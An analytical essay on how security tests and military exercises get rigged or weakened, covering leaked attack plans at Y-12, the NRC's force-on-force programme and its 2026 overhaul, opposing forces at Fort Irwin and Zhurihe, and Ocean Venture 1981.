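A live test at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so planners ran computer simulations of attacks and checked some of the results with live tests. The simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four live tests held on 26 June 2003. The guards won all four, and the government's site manager suspected that information about the tests had leaked.

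The mismatch alone didn't prove that anything was wrong, since live tests are partly meant to check the computer's predictions. But the manager asked for an investigation, and the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed the suspicion. Two participants on the guards' side had viewed simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others to do. The inspectors watched the same simulations and found that certain events would reveal which attack was under way, although the order of the attacks was supposed to be secret. They called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

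According to The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*, a senior vice president of Wackenhut, the security firm that guarded the plant, said the two supervisors the inspectors identified were standing in for absent supervisors, who had gone through the same material with other supervisors two weeks earlier. If that is right, more than two supervisors knew the plans.

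The inspectors also interviewed more than thirty current and former guards and supervisors. Several described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, and whether there would be a diversion. A guard had followed the attackers as they toured the site to prepare. By their account, managers had also swapped in their best people, or kept six or seven extra guards armed and waiting, and some guards had disabled their laser sensors so that they could not be counted as killed. Before one test in late 2000 or early 2001, managers had reportedly given out the target and the exact number of attackers about three weeks ahead.

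Nobody could produce documents to support these accounts, and two Wackenhut employees the witnesses had named denied leaking anything. They said training concentrated on the site's weakest points, which the tests also attacked, so a guard might mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. That could explain why guards expected an attack on a particular building, but not how they knew the number of attackers. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found the witnesses credible.

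Wackenhut took over only in January 2000, so earlier contractors employed the guards during most of the period the witnesses described. This suggests that the way the department organised the tests was more to blame than any one company. Wackenhut helped to plan tests that its own guards then took, and the department considered its performance when setting its fee. The inspectors recommended that the department reconsider letting one contractor both plan the tests and supply the guards. Their public findings describe no tip from the attackers, although Time's *Are These Towers Safe?* later said that Wackenhut "attackers" had tipped off Wackenhut guards.

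Test material leaked again at Y-12 in 2012, when the department sent inspectors to test the guards after a real security breach that July. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) examined the leak. According to the news report *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government e-mailed a test to the plant's main contractor without instructions to keep it secret, and the contractor forwarded it to the guard company. Shift captains and their subordinates then used it as a "training aid". The test's heading included the words "Test Key", which the employees said they had not noticed. They also denied any intent to cheat, which the investigators found questionable but could not disprove.

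### Reactor tests in the 1990s

The mock attacks on power reactors are the closest precedent for testing a private firm under public rules, which AI companies may also face. A reactor's operator has a commercial reason to pass and to spend as little as it can on guards. A public agency defines the threat the plant must withstand, judges the test, and can fine the operator or shut the plant down. In the military cases, by contrast, armed forces were testing their own plans. Even the military test offices that Congress created examine what the government buys for itself.

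In the 1990s, though, no law or regulation required the tests, and the companies took part by agreement. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), by the GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, reviewed reports on all 80 tests held between 1991 and 2001. Each plant had a test about once every eight years, with up to twelve months' notice, and many used the time to add guards, barriers or training. Plants lost at least one mock attack in 10 of the 45 tests (22 per cent) for which the reports recorded such additions, and in 19 of the 35 tests (54 per cent) for which plants relied on their normal defences.

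The true gap may be different, because the reports missed many of the extra guards. A commission official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 tests had used more guards than the plant's security plan called for, by an average of 80 per cent. At least seven of the 35 supposedly normal tests must therefore have had extra guards. The plants could send these guards home afterwards, because the commission could hold them only to their written plans. The commission stopped allowing extra guards in November 2000, eight tests before it suspended the programme.

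The attackers were also unrealistic. They were off-duty guards, guards from other plants and managers, and GAO pointed out that some had an interest in losing. They generally carried rubber guns, and the plant's own employees decided who had hit whom. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that GAO had mischaracterised its inspections and ignored security improvements since 2001. GAO preferred the Energy Department's methods, which included trained attackers, laser equipment and a rule that sites keep any defences they added for a test. But those methods did not stop guards at Y-12, one of the department's own sites, from learning the plan.

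Even in these easy tests, 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 had failed to stop the attackers, according to Lyman's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). (GAO's figures give 29 failures in all 80 tests, so either the plants improved sharply after 1998 or the two counts differ.) Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter reactor security, writes that the industry pressed the commission to end the programme and that the commission did so that summer. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent. The dispute reached the press, and the commission reinstated the tests.

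The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the commission watched. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman believes the commission was about to accept the proposal when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made that politically impossible. His account is partisan, and in one respect it makes the old programme look better than it was. He says the commission supplied the attackers, but GAO and the commission's own inspector general both found that the plants did.

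### Wackenhut on both sides

In 2003 the commission piloted a harder version of the tests and found that some attackers lacked the skills of a credible enemy. Its staff wanted trained attackers who would perform consistently. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), industry executives objected that a single team would keep improving until it was more dangerous than the threat the plants had to withstand. The objection has some merit, because the commission requires plants to defeat only a defined threat. But the commission could have used a skilled team and limited its size and weapons.

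In December 2003 the staff gave the commissioners five options and recommended that the industry recruit and train the attackers to the commission's standards. The staff's paper did not mention that the Energy Department had offered in writing to supply a team. A manager said he had told the commissioners that the department could supply one, but the chairman and two commissioners did not recall hearing of the offer. Accepting it might not have kept Wackenhut out, because the department would probably have used Wackenhut Services, the subsidiary that guarded Y-12 but no power reactors.

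The commissioners accepted the recommendation, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, invited bids. It received two bids and, in June 2004, hired Wackenhut, whose guards already protected about half of the country's nuclear power plants. *POGO's Letter to NRC Chairman Diaz*, from the Project On Government Oversight, a group that investigates government misconduct, called this "a blatant conflict of interest". A director at the commission also worried that Wackenhut might attack plants guarded by its competitors harder than those it guarded itself.

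The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) answered that its own staff, not Wackenhut, designed, ran and judged the exercises, and that observers would notice attackers who held back. The industry's chief nuclear officer said Wackenhut had won the contract because of its extensive security experience, and that special-operations veterans would help develop the attacks (quoted in NEI Nuclear Notes, 2005). Wackenhut argued that any firm qualified for the work would also be guarding plants. One commissioner said the old system had been worse because a plant's own guards had sometimes played the attackers, which may be the best argument for the new system.

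The industry also promised that the manager of the attack team would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, that recruits would come from competitors' plants too, and that nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked. About a third of the team came from other firms. Under these rules, Wackenhut employees could still attack a plant that other Wackenhut employees guarded.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General considered the promises reasonable, watched exercises at three plants and found no sign that guards knew the plans. But the promises were voluntary, and the commission had no power to enforce them. The institute's security director admitted that the institute had to take the chief executive's word about the reporting line. The commission had also sent out its test schedule earlier than necessary, and a plant employee on loan to the institute may have passed on a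 test date. In March 2006 the manager responsible for keeping the attackers separate from the guards moved to another job within Wackenhut.

### The 2005 law and the present attack teams

Congress required the tests in section 651 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act. The commission must carry out security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises at least once every three years. The exercises must simulate the defined threat as fully as practicable. Each year the commission must also report to Congress, in secret and public versions, on the results and any corrections.

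The law requires the commission to "mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the results", but lets it decide what is "necessary and appropriate". This did not oblige the commission to take the attack teams away from the industry, and it has not done so. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Background on NRC's Force-on-Force Program* lists two teams, one managed by the Nuclear Energy Institute and the other by the power companies Entergy and NextEra. Since 2019 other companies have been able to form their own teams with the commission's approval.

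The commission's staff name three protections against conflicts of interest: an attack team independent of the plant, laser equipment that the government supplies and maintains, and attack scenarios that the commission writes. Military special-operations advisers help the commission's inspectors oversee the attackers. The plant can challenge a scenario before the exercise if it thinks the attack is unrealistic or exceeds the defined threat. If a failure by the controllers or some other problem distorts the exercise badly enough, the inspectors can declare the result "indeterminate". This category, which the organisers of Millennium Challenge did not have, lets an umpire discard a bad test without declaring a winner.

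The Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed 33 exercises at 18 sites in 2025. The guards' performance was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two, according to the commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. From 2018 to 2025, their performance was ineffective in eight exercises, with no more than two in any year. The commission rated the resulting findings as having very low security significance.

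The plants have probably improved a good deal since the 1990s, because they now fail less often against better-trained attackers. Lyman agrees, though he estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year. Outsiders cannot check much of this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in *NRC Response to Letters to NRC Chairman Nils J. Diaz* (2004) that it would withhold detailed findings because terrorists could use them to choose a target. That is a sound reason for secrecy, but the public has only the totals to judge by.

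### The decision to let plants run the tests

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut the number of mock attacks it runs from three per inspection to two in about 2014. In May 2025 an executive order directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry, and that July the Nuclear Energy Institute asked it to stop leading the exercises altogether. In January 2026 the commission cut its own exercises to one per inspection and added observation of exercises run by the plants.

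The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff did not recommend going that far. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), they proposed a return to two commission-run exercises, because a single one may end quickly or test only one kind of attack. They also proposed that the commission choose the targets and the main features of the attack, then let the plant write the detailed scenario, subject to the commission's approval. The staff drew partly on the Energy Department's practice of choosing from scenarios that each site has prepared. At Y-12, that department's inspector general had questioned whether the people taking a test should help plan it.

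In April 2026 the commissioners approved the larger role for plants but kept one exercise instead of two. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) noted that they also went beyond the staff's proposals. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Staff Requirements* (2026), once the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, each plant will conduct one exercise, which inspectors will only observe. The commissioners expect to move away from the attack teams and laser equipment used in the commission's own tests. The staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028.

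The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) defends the wider overhaul as a way to concentrate on the most important parts of security with about half the resources. Plants must still meet the same requirement to defend themselves, and inspectors will still follow up weaknesses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) compares the future exercises to professional wrestling and argues that the conflict of interest violates the law. The law's wording is open to dispute, since the commission could argue that it still conducts the evaluation when the plant conducts the exercise. The commission's lawyers did not object to the staff's proposals, but those proposals kept the commission in charge of the exercises.

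The staff's own account shows the loss of independence. The three protections they named do not apply when inspectors observe an exercise that a plant runs. Unless the plan due in 2028 replaces those protections, the company will choose the attack, the attackers and the equipment for a test of its own guards.

The commissioners also agreed to stop treating exercises as wins or losses. The staff argued that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" encouraged plants to dispute scenarios instead of correcting weaknesses, and that pauses and simulated actions can distort a result. That is a good reason not to punish a plant for one defeat, but the commission could still record the defeat. Under the staff's proposal, the annual report to Congress would no longer give formal outcomes. The commissioners have told the staff to respond promptly if security declines, but Congress would have no new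 count to compare with the eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025.

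## Opposing forces that are allowed to win: Fort Irwin, Zhurihe and recent exercises

From 2028, US power companies are due to run the mock attacks on their own guards. The US Army does the opposite at its National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in the Californian desert, where a resident unit has played the enemy since 1980. That unit fights all year and beats most of the brigades the army sends. China set up a similar arrangement in 2014 at Zhurihe, in Inner Mongolia, after years of exercises in which the home side was supposed to win. At both bases, the visiting unit counts as the home side because it is the one being tested.

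### A permanent enemy at Fort Irwin

The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment plays the opposing force at Fort Irwin. It has nearly 200 vehicles rebuilt to look Russian, and its soldiers know the 1,000 square miles of desert far better than any visiting unit does. During the Cold War, the resident unit posed as a Soviet regiment. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1989 that visiting units spent up to a year preparing for their fourteen days in the field.

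Cox (2019), a reporter, spent five days at the base and watched an armoured brigade attack Razish, a fictional town. The brigade waited overnight, then drove through a gap in the obstacles. Infantry in bulky chemical suits ran for the nearest buildings under rifle and machine-gun fire.

Lasers are used to score most of the shooting, as they are in the mock attacks on nuclear plants. Each pulse carries a code for the type of weapon, so a rifle cannot destroy a tank. The base also tracks vehicles electronically, and its staff can later replay where everyone was and who shot whom. Lasers cannot simulate artillery shells or mines, so people have to judge their effects.

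The observers belong to the Operations Group, which is separate from both the regiment and the visiting unit. Pritt (2024) gives their title as observer coach trainers in *Thinking Inside the Box*, a podcast from the base. They follow the visiting unit through the battle, then lead a review in which the unit's leaders compare their plan with what happened and try to explain the difference. If a commander remembers a close fight but the record shows that his scouts were dead before the main force moved, he has to explain the loss of the scouts.

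### How often visitors lose, and whether they improve

The evidence that visitors usually lose is strong, but it is mostly testimony. In *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 1*, Colonel John Rosenberger wrote that the regiment is "seldom defeated", although it fights with 1960s and 1970s technology against brigades with the army's newest equipment. He was addressing fellow officers, many of whom the regiment had beaten, and he expected few of them to disagree. The 2024 podcast episode was called "Why the OPFOR Wins" (OPFOR is the army's abbreviation for opposing force). None of these sources gives a percentage, which would mean little without a fixed definition of winning.

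It is harder to show that the training works. The visiting brigades' defeats cannot show it, because each brigade goes home after losing and the next one has not had the same practice. A proper comparison would measure how similar units, some trained at Fort Irwin and some not, performed in the same later fight.

The regiment itself may be the best indirect evidence. Its soldiers come from the same army as the visitors and have older equipment, and their main advantage is more practice against a live enemy. But they also know the ground better, and nobody can tell from the results how much of their success that explains.

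### Staged victories in China

Red is the home side in Chinese exercises. *The Evolution of the PLA's Red-Blue Exercises* (Logan, 2017) collects complaints from the Chinese military's own press that People's Liberation Army (PLA) organisers had often given Red important information about Blue, and had designed scenarios so that Red would always win, to protect the reputation of the units taking part. One report called for an end to the belief that "Red must always win, Blue must always lose".

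Blue also had reasons to let Red win. *The Wolves of Zhurihe* (Li, 2015) explains that ordinary units took turns playing the enemy and were meant to delay Red without defeating it. An officer who beat a well-known unit risked offending the generals above it, which could end his career in an army where advancement depends on patronage. A Red commander could give orders that lost him much of his force and still expect to win. PLA brigade commanders thus had the same assurance of victory that Schlieffen had given Kaiser Wilhelm II.

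The remedy was a permanent Blue unit, the 195th Mechanised Infantry Brigade. *揭秘“中国第一蓝军旅”* (Zhang, Song and Wang, 2015), a feature on "China's number one Blue brigade" in the military's official newspaper, describes its history. At the end of 2013 the army moved the brigade from its parent formation to the Zhurihe training base, so it no longer shared a commander with units it might have to beat. The formal order making it a Blue brigade followed in January 2014.

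### Six defeats out of seven

The brigade's first big series, Stride 2014, ran from 31 May to 28 July. *'Opposing force' helps China toughen up troops* (People's Daily Online, 2014) reported that earlier exercises had usually been scripted but that this one was "for real". Blue won six of the seven battles, losing only to the brigade from the Shenyang military region.

Unlike the official score, Li's list has six battles, five of them Red defeats and one a "win/draw". He thinks the seventh brigade, from the Beijing region, may have been a test unit before the main series. If the official score includes that rehearsal, the two counts otherwise agree. Red's one success came after the brigade's senior commanders had all been "killed", and a captain finished the fight with a battalion assembled from the survivors.

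Zhang and his colleagues report that by the end of the first battle Red had lost 45 per cent of its strength and Blue 24.1 per cent. Li says that most visiting units lost between 30 and 50 per cent before they made contact with Blue's ground troops. Logan describes an inventive group of Blue soldiers who arrived at a Red camp posing as local officials with gifts of potatoes and cabbages, and captured the commander when he came out to thank them.

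Red kept losing, and by late September 2015 Blue had won 31 battles and lost two, according to Zhang and colleagues. In *The Biggest Loser in Chinese Military Reforms*, Blasko (2019) looked at the large exercises that send brigades to distant bases, including artillery and air-defence exercises held elsewhere. He found that Red won none of the 29 held in 2015, and he could identify only one Red victory at brigade level in any year, the one in 2014. He added that this resembles the experience of American units at Fort Irwin.

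### Are the published defeats managed?

The organisers gave Blue large advantages, though nobody has produced evidence that they scripted Red's defeats as they had once scripted its victories. Blue controlled the air and the artillery, and Red had to do without advanced reconnaissance. Popular Science's *Stride 2015* (2015) reports that the moderators told Blue where Red was and supplied it with air strikes and the occasional nuclear strike. A hard test may need such advantages, and Blue's tanks were an obsolete type. But a good brigade could still lose under these conditions, so the score is weak evidence of how Red would do against a real enemy.

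Blue also adjusts its effort to its opponent. Zhang and colleagues quote its rule, which is roughly to be strong enough for a strong opponent but not too strong for a weak one. This is sensible for training, since a visiting unit that is wiped out in an hour learns little, but it means that the margin of a defeat partly reflects Blue's choice. The directing staff also set the scoring. In the opening battle of 2015, they ruled that Blue had to destroy 30 per cent of Red's force to win the first round. The fight was going so badly that Blue's commander radioed his anti-tank team to ask whether it could find any targets. The team drove deep behind Red's lines, and Red's losses reached 50 per cent.

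An opposing force can also care so much about winning that it trains the visiting troops poorly. Xinmin Evening News (2025) describes another Blue unit, a battalion formed in 2018, whose soldiers told one another before their first exercise that they must not lose face. When Red found the battalion, one crew stayed hidden in a good position instead of helping the others, and later ambushed several Red vehicles. The directors said the battalion had used the wrong tactics and had failed to give the visitors the training they needed. During the 195th's first victory in 2014, a professor on the control staff made a similar complaint, that its troops did not move like the enemy they were imitating. In 2016 the army issued standards for judging Blue on whether it resembled the enemy, was realistic and was hard to beat.

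The strongest reason for suspicion is political. Xi Jinping, China's leader, personally approved Stride 2014 and wanted to shake the army out of its peacetime habits. The organisers encouraged reports of defeat and forbade recriminations against Blue, and state media covered Red's losses with some relish. An officer who admitted losing at Zhurihe was therefore doing what his superiors asked. Gill (2026) describes what the Chinese authorities call formalism, in which units criticise themselves for generic faults and omit the real ones. The organiser of Stride 2014 blamed weak command, poor cooperation and misuse of new equipment, which could be said of almost any army.

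Ten years later, in March 2024, General He Weidong, then one of China's most senior officers, called for a crackdown on "fake combat capabilities". Rediff (2024) reports that analysts took this to cast doubt on both the realism of the exercises and the quality of equipment. The general's remark was only one line long, so it is not clear which exercises he meant, if any.

Foreign analysts mostly accept that the training has improved. T2COM's *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), a US Army report, finds dedicated opposing forces across the Chinese services and credits the reforms of the past decade with major improvements. But it relies a good deal on Chinese media, as does Blasko. The defeats of 2014 were probably real, because the old system gave everyone involved a reason to hide them and the figures are more specific than propaganda required. But the leadership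 chose which defeats to publish and what lesson to draw from them, and outsiders have no independent log to check.

### Taiwan and Estonia

Taiwan has rehearsed its defence against a Chinese invasion since 1984 in an annual exercise called Han Kuang, which critics long dismissed as staged. In 2024 the organisers gave ground troops less guidance, to prepare them for fighting with their communications cut. But Focus Taiwan reported that the exercise would have no "red" invading forces, often played by special forces and marines in the past, so no opponent could exploit the troops' bad decisions.

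Yu and Lin report that the 2025 exercise lasted ten days and nine nights, twice as long as usual. The defence ministry said the exercise had no scripts or fixed timelines, according to Chung, a journalist in Taipei. In August 2026 the military went further and, on American advice, withheld the full plans from its field officers to see how they would react. FAPA, a group that lobbies for Taiwan in Washington, presents this as an answer to the old criticism in *Han Kuang Tests U.S.-Style Command Practices & Taiwan’s Defense Mobilization* (2026). When the exercise ended, the defence minister urged officers to fix the problems it had revealed, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported.

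Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense lists its "unscripted" Han Kuang exercise among the ways it verifies its defence plans. Removing the script is an improvement, because officers who have not read it cannot rehearse their responses. But the ministry can remove the script and still not let the defenders lose. To test the plans, it needs to find out whether an invading force that is free to choose its own moves ever gets ashore. The ministry's public descriptions concentrate on the exercise's realism and length, which do not show whether this happens.

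Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise held in Estonia in May 2025, had an opposing force that could win. Part of that force was made up of Ukrainian drone operators who had recently fought in the war with Russia. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about ten of them had knocked out 17 armoured vehicles in half a day. The Ukrainians were guests, so they had no superiors in a NATO army to offend by winning. How much the figure means depends on how the umpires scored drone hits, because the drones carried no live warheads. The story also suited people who wanted NATO to spend more on drones, so it calls for some of the same caution as Zhurihe. Still, the defeat exposed NATO troops to a weapon they had little experience of facing, without the losses of a real battle.

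### Did US Marines ask for a reset in 2021?

In November 2021 the *Daily Telegraph*, a British newspaper, reported that Royal Marines had "dominated" US Marines at Twentynine Palms in California, forced them to surrender and made them ask for a reset halfway through a five-day battle. According to the report, as summarised in *Marine Corps calls BS on reports they surrendered to British troops* (Schogol, 2021), the British had expanded their territory from less than 20 per cent of the area to more than 65 per cent.

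The story was wrong about who fought whom. The British unit, 40 Commando, belonged to an opposing force led by the 7th Marine Regiment, an American unit based at Twentynine Palms. That force fought the visiting 3rd Marine Regiment. Milburn, a retired Marine colonel who was there, says in *No ‘surrender’* (2021) that 40 Commando never fought an American unit on its own, so it had no chance to dominate one. Even the Royal Navy's boastful *Royal Marines complete Mojave Desert exercises with fiery five-day battle* (2021) credits the allies and mentions neither a surrender nor a reset.

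The claim of a reset is harder to settle. A Marine Corps spokesman said that the exercise "does not provide an opportunity to 'surrender,' 'keep score,' or 'reset'", in a statement quoted in Marine Corps Times' *US Marine Corps rebuffs report that Royal Marines dominated in training exercise* (2021). The spokesman also said that organisers adjust scenarios "as needed" to meet training objectives. Milburn, however, describes a kind of reset, in which troops who became casualties went to a "Zombie FOB" (a forward operating base for the dead) until the organisers brought them back to life.

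Accounts still differ on whether the organisers brought back a whole beaten force at once. The War Zone's *Marine Corps Rejects Reports That It ‘Surrendered’ To British Forces During Exercise* quotes George Hasseltine, a Marine veteran, who had heard from contacts at the base that the allied side "isolated and destroyed" the all-American one. He wrote that stopping there would have been a waste, so "they regenerated and kept fighting". Milburn says there was no such reset, and that play stopped for several hours only because a platoon of trucks had gone missing. StrategyPage (2021) reports, without giving a source, that the Americans suggested ending one part early because the British had finished it faster than planned.

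Milburn is the only one of the three who says he was present. That favours his version, though he spent 31 years in the Marine Corps and was plainly annoyed by the article. A pause for missing trucks could easily have been retold as a reset. There is no good evidence that the Americans asked for a reset. If Hasseltine's contacts were right, the organisers did nothing improper either, because the exercise was meant to train both regiments for the full five days.

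### Why losing is tolerable here

The obvious explanation is that these exercises test units rather than doctrines or budgets. A brigade that loses at Fort Irwin goes home with a list of faults, but its loss doesn't discredit the army's doctrine. Millennium Challenge 2002, by contrast, tested the organisers' own doctrine. The 2021 dispute fits this explanation. The commander of 40 Commando announced that "our success has proved the new commando force concept", and Milburn connects the newspaper coverage to British defence cuts and the Royal Marines' search for a new role. A training result that nobody would otherwise have noticed became an argument about the Marines' purpose, which led to the dispute over who had won.

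But a test that judges only units can still be rigged. China's old exercises judged units too, and the organisers staged them to protect those units' reputations. The mock attacks at Y-12 tested only guards, but the contractor's fee depended partly on its performance, and the attack plans leaked.

According to Li, Stride 2014 in effect also tested doctrine, namely a reform of the early 2000s that had turned many of the army's divisions into smaller, more mobile brigades. Some of the beaten brigades had China's newest tanks. Officials blamed commanders and the old way of training, although the army could have concluded that the reform had failed. The army went on to organise still more of its force into brigades. Xi could accept the defeats because they supported changes he already wanted.

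Fort Irwin and Zhurihe have two other things in common that probably matter more. The opposing force does not answer to the unit it is fighting, so its officers risk nothing by beating a visitor. Nearly every visitor loses, so defeat is ordinary. A commander whose brigade was the only one to lose that year would have much more to explain and more reason to ask for an easier opponent.

These protections would come under pressure if the US Army began to need victories at Fort Irwin. In late 2025 or early 2026 an armoured brigade went there as part of a programme to test new ways of fighting. Yano (2026), in *Black Jack Soldiers, Operational Evaluation Command drive Learning at Speed*, an official army article, quotes the verdict that "this rotation validated our warfighting method". A brigade can learn a lot from losing a battle, but the army will find it harder to give up a method it has announced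 as validated, and the next brigade to try it will be risking that claim as well as its own reputation.

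## How institutions weaken a test without cancelling it

An army that wants to protect a method it has declared validated attracts less attention by weakening the next hard exercise than by cancelling it. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended its mock attacks on reactors in 1998, the press reported the dispute and the commission reinstated the mock attacks. A weakened test also produces a result that officials can quote, and the reputation of the people who tried to make the plan fail can make that result more credible. Van Riper told Zenko that he had dreaded another press release with his name on it, like the one after Unified Vision 2001, "validating a concept that had failed".

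In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) divide a military wargame into ten elements, from its objectives to its audience, and say the game can go wrong in any of them. They call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, and they accept that one objective might be to win support for a doctrine. By that definition, a rigged game that convinced its audience could count as healthy, although they warn that healthy games can have harmful side effects. The following table also divides a test into parts, but it sorts cases by where someone intervened or where the terms favoured one side. Ocean Venture 1981 was a US naval exercise, described below.

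| Where | Cases | Who gains | Usual legitimate reason | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario and weapons | Blue's future weapons in Millennium Challenge; the late start for Britain's Mobile Force in 1934; Chinese exercises before 2014 | The plan's sponsor; in 1934, the troops without tanks | A test of a future force needs future equipment, and every game needs limits | Planning papers older than the result |
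| Advance warning | Y-12 in 2003; reactor tests in the 1990s; Chinese exercises before 2014 | The people under test, and any contractor whose fee depends on them | Armed guards must know that an attack is a drill | Often none, unless the result contradicts a prediction |
| Adjudication | The carriers in the Midway game; Blue's ships in Millennium Challenge; the air attacks of 1934 | The side that would otherwise lose | Dice and software can produce absurd results | Two different scores, if someone keeps the original |
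| Command of the opposing force | The orders that bypassed Van Riper; the limits on Wilhelm II's opponents | Organisers with a timetable, or a ruler who must not lose | Troops and time are limited | Written orders and angry opponents |
| Wording of the report | Unified Vision 2001; the "validated" concepts of Millennium Challenge | Officials who promised a success | A summary has to leave things out | Conclusions that the detailed record does not support |
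| Publication | Ocean Venture 1981; Van Riper's report; detailed findings on reactor security | An organisation that needs money or public trust | Details could help an enemy | Dates, secrecy stamps and later releases |

### Changes before and during play

Organisers choose the scenario before anyone has lost, so a biased one rarely looks like cheating. The individual choices also tend to be small. In the report that the National Security Archive obtained, Van Riper complained that the simulated news network in Millennium Challenge heavily favoured Blue. He also noted that nearly every country in the region had taken Blue's side by the second day, without any diplomacy that he could see. He rated the effect of the news coverage as minor and that of the alliances as moderate, and neither would have convinced an outsider that the game was fixed.

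GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) reports that officials, contractors and staff at federally funded research centres who run wargames for the Pentagon described them as somewhat vulnerable to bias, such as a design that leads to a foregone conclusion. But a design can also be skewed unintentionally. Outside organisers often cannot see classified data on what weapons can do, which officials said makes their games less realistic. A weak enemy in the planning papers therefore shows that a game was unequal, but not whether anyone intended it to be.

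Advance warning is harder to detect. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, the June 2003 test at Y-12 was meant to obtain realistic data for the plant's security plan. If the leak had gone unnoticed, four wins by forewarned guards would have gone into that plan as evidence that they could stop such attacks. The leak came to light only because the results contradicted the computer's predictions. If the guards had been expected to win, the tip-off would probably have left no sign.

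Adjudication is easier to see but harder to judge, because umpires need wide discretion. Thompson (1982), in *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?*, explains the difficulty from his work as a civilian analyst with the US Sixth Fleet. An umpire may rule long after a shot is fired, so a carrier can send aircraft to attack enemy ships whose missiles have already crippled it, and someone then has to sort out what happened. By then the umpire may also know which ships the next phase of the exercise needs.

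Organisers who take over the opposing force leave clearer evidence, because they have to give someone an order and that person may resent it. Thompson describes an innocent version, in which the authority controlling a large naval exercise hurries the two fleets into contact so that everyone gets more practice. This restricts both sides, so it would not excuse an order like the one in Millennium Challenge, under which only Red's batteries had to switch on their radars and absorb the expected strikes.

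### Overclaiming afterwards

An analyst can overstate a conclusion without lying. Thompson writes that commanders want results quickly, and that an analyst short of time may look only for evidence that supports a hypothesis. The analyst then reports the hypothesis as a finding, though with more time they might have built an equally good case against it. Thompson advises readers to be suspicious of conclusions presented without an argument, especially sweeping ones.

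Haste is a poor explanation for what officials said about Millennium Challenge, because they had made large claims before it started. Kernan had promised free play, and Zenko reports that he later told reporters, "And I used it, and I wished I hadn't." The vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said he absolutely believed that nobody had rigged the exercise. He may have been sincere, since a senior officer in Washington would normally learn about an exercise from the summary. Anyone who makes the summary more favourable than the results also misleads the leaders of his own organisation, who decide what to buy.

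### Ocean Venture 1981

Ocean Venture 1981 was the largest exercise the US Atlantic Fleet had ever held, and the handling of one critical analysis of it raised the same problem at the last stage, publication. Blue, the NATO side, had to protect two American carriers, the *Eisenhower* and the *Forrestal*, in the Norwegian Sea against an enemy called Orange. Lieutenant Commander Dean Knuth was the exercise's chief analyst and also advised the British admiral responsible for protecting the carriers. The Navy maintained that the carriers had done well enough to justify buying two more nuclear-powered ones.

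Knuth disagreed. He told the *Washington Post* that he found it hard to accept that the carriers had reached the Norwegian Sea without a successful attack on them, even though the Orange threat was very low. Orange had only a handful of submarines, while by his count the Soviet Union had 260 that could attack ships with torpedoes or missiles. Most of Orange's ships and submarines then went into port, so he considered what happened after that less important. He had helped to defend the carriers that he said had been hit, so his claim did not protect his own record.

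Mintz (1982), in *Article Critical of Carriers Stamped 'Secret' by Navy*, reconstructed what happened to Knuth's analysis. In December 1981 Knuth sent a draft article to *Proceedings*, the magazine of the unofficial Naval Institute, which had requested it. That month the institute asked Navy security officials to check the draft for classified material. On 16 March 1982 the admiral commanding the Atlantic Fleet briefed a Senate subcommittee on the exercise. Senator Gary Hart, who wanted to replace one of the proposed large carriers with two smaller ones, obtained Knuth's draft and sent it to the subcommittee's chairman on 26 April. Three days later, committee staff asked the Navy about it. The next day, the Navy telephoned the magazine's managing editor to say the article was secret.

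The Senate began debating the defence bill the following Monday. The two carriers would cost $6.8 billion, more than any other weapon in it.

The timing is suspicious, because the Navy had held the draft for about four months and classified it one day after the Senate staff asked. But the institute had requested the review itself, and the Senate's question may only have reminded someone of a forgotten draft. An account of how submarines got close to carriers could also have helped the Soviet navy. John Lehman, the Navy secretary at the time, gave another possible reason in an interview published by CIMSEC, a maritime security website. He said that these early exercises were meant to train and test, but that the message they sent was much more important. If the aim was to impress Moscow, an article explaining how easily the carriers could be hit would have undermined that message. That aim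 would also make the exercise a doubtful basis for telling Congress that carriers were safe.

The stamp kept the article out of the magazine during the debate and made it harder for senators to discuss the details in public. It did not hide the analysis from the Senate, since Hart already had it. Hart accused the Navy of giving the subcommittee an inaccurate picture. The chairman, William Cohen, reviewed the material and replied that "the subcommittee was not misled". Neither man was neutral, since Cohen had supported the large carriers and Hart opposed buying both.

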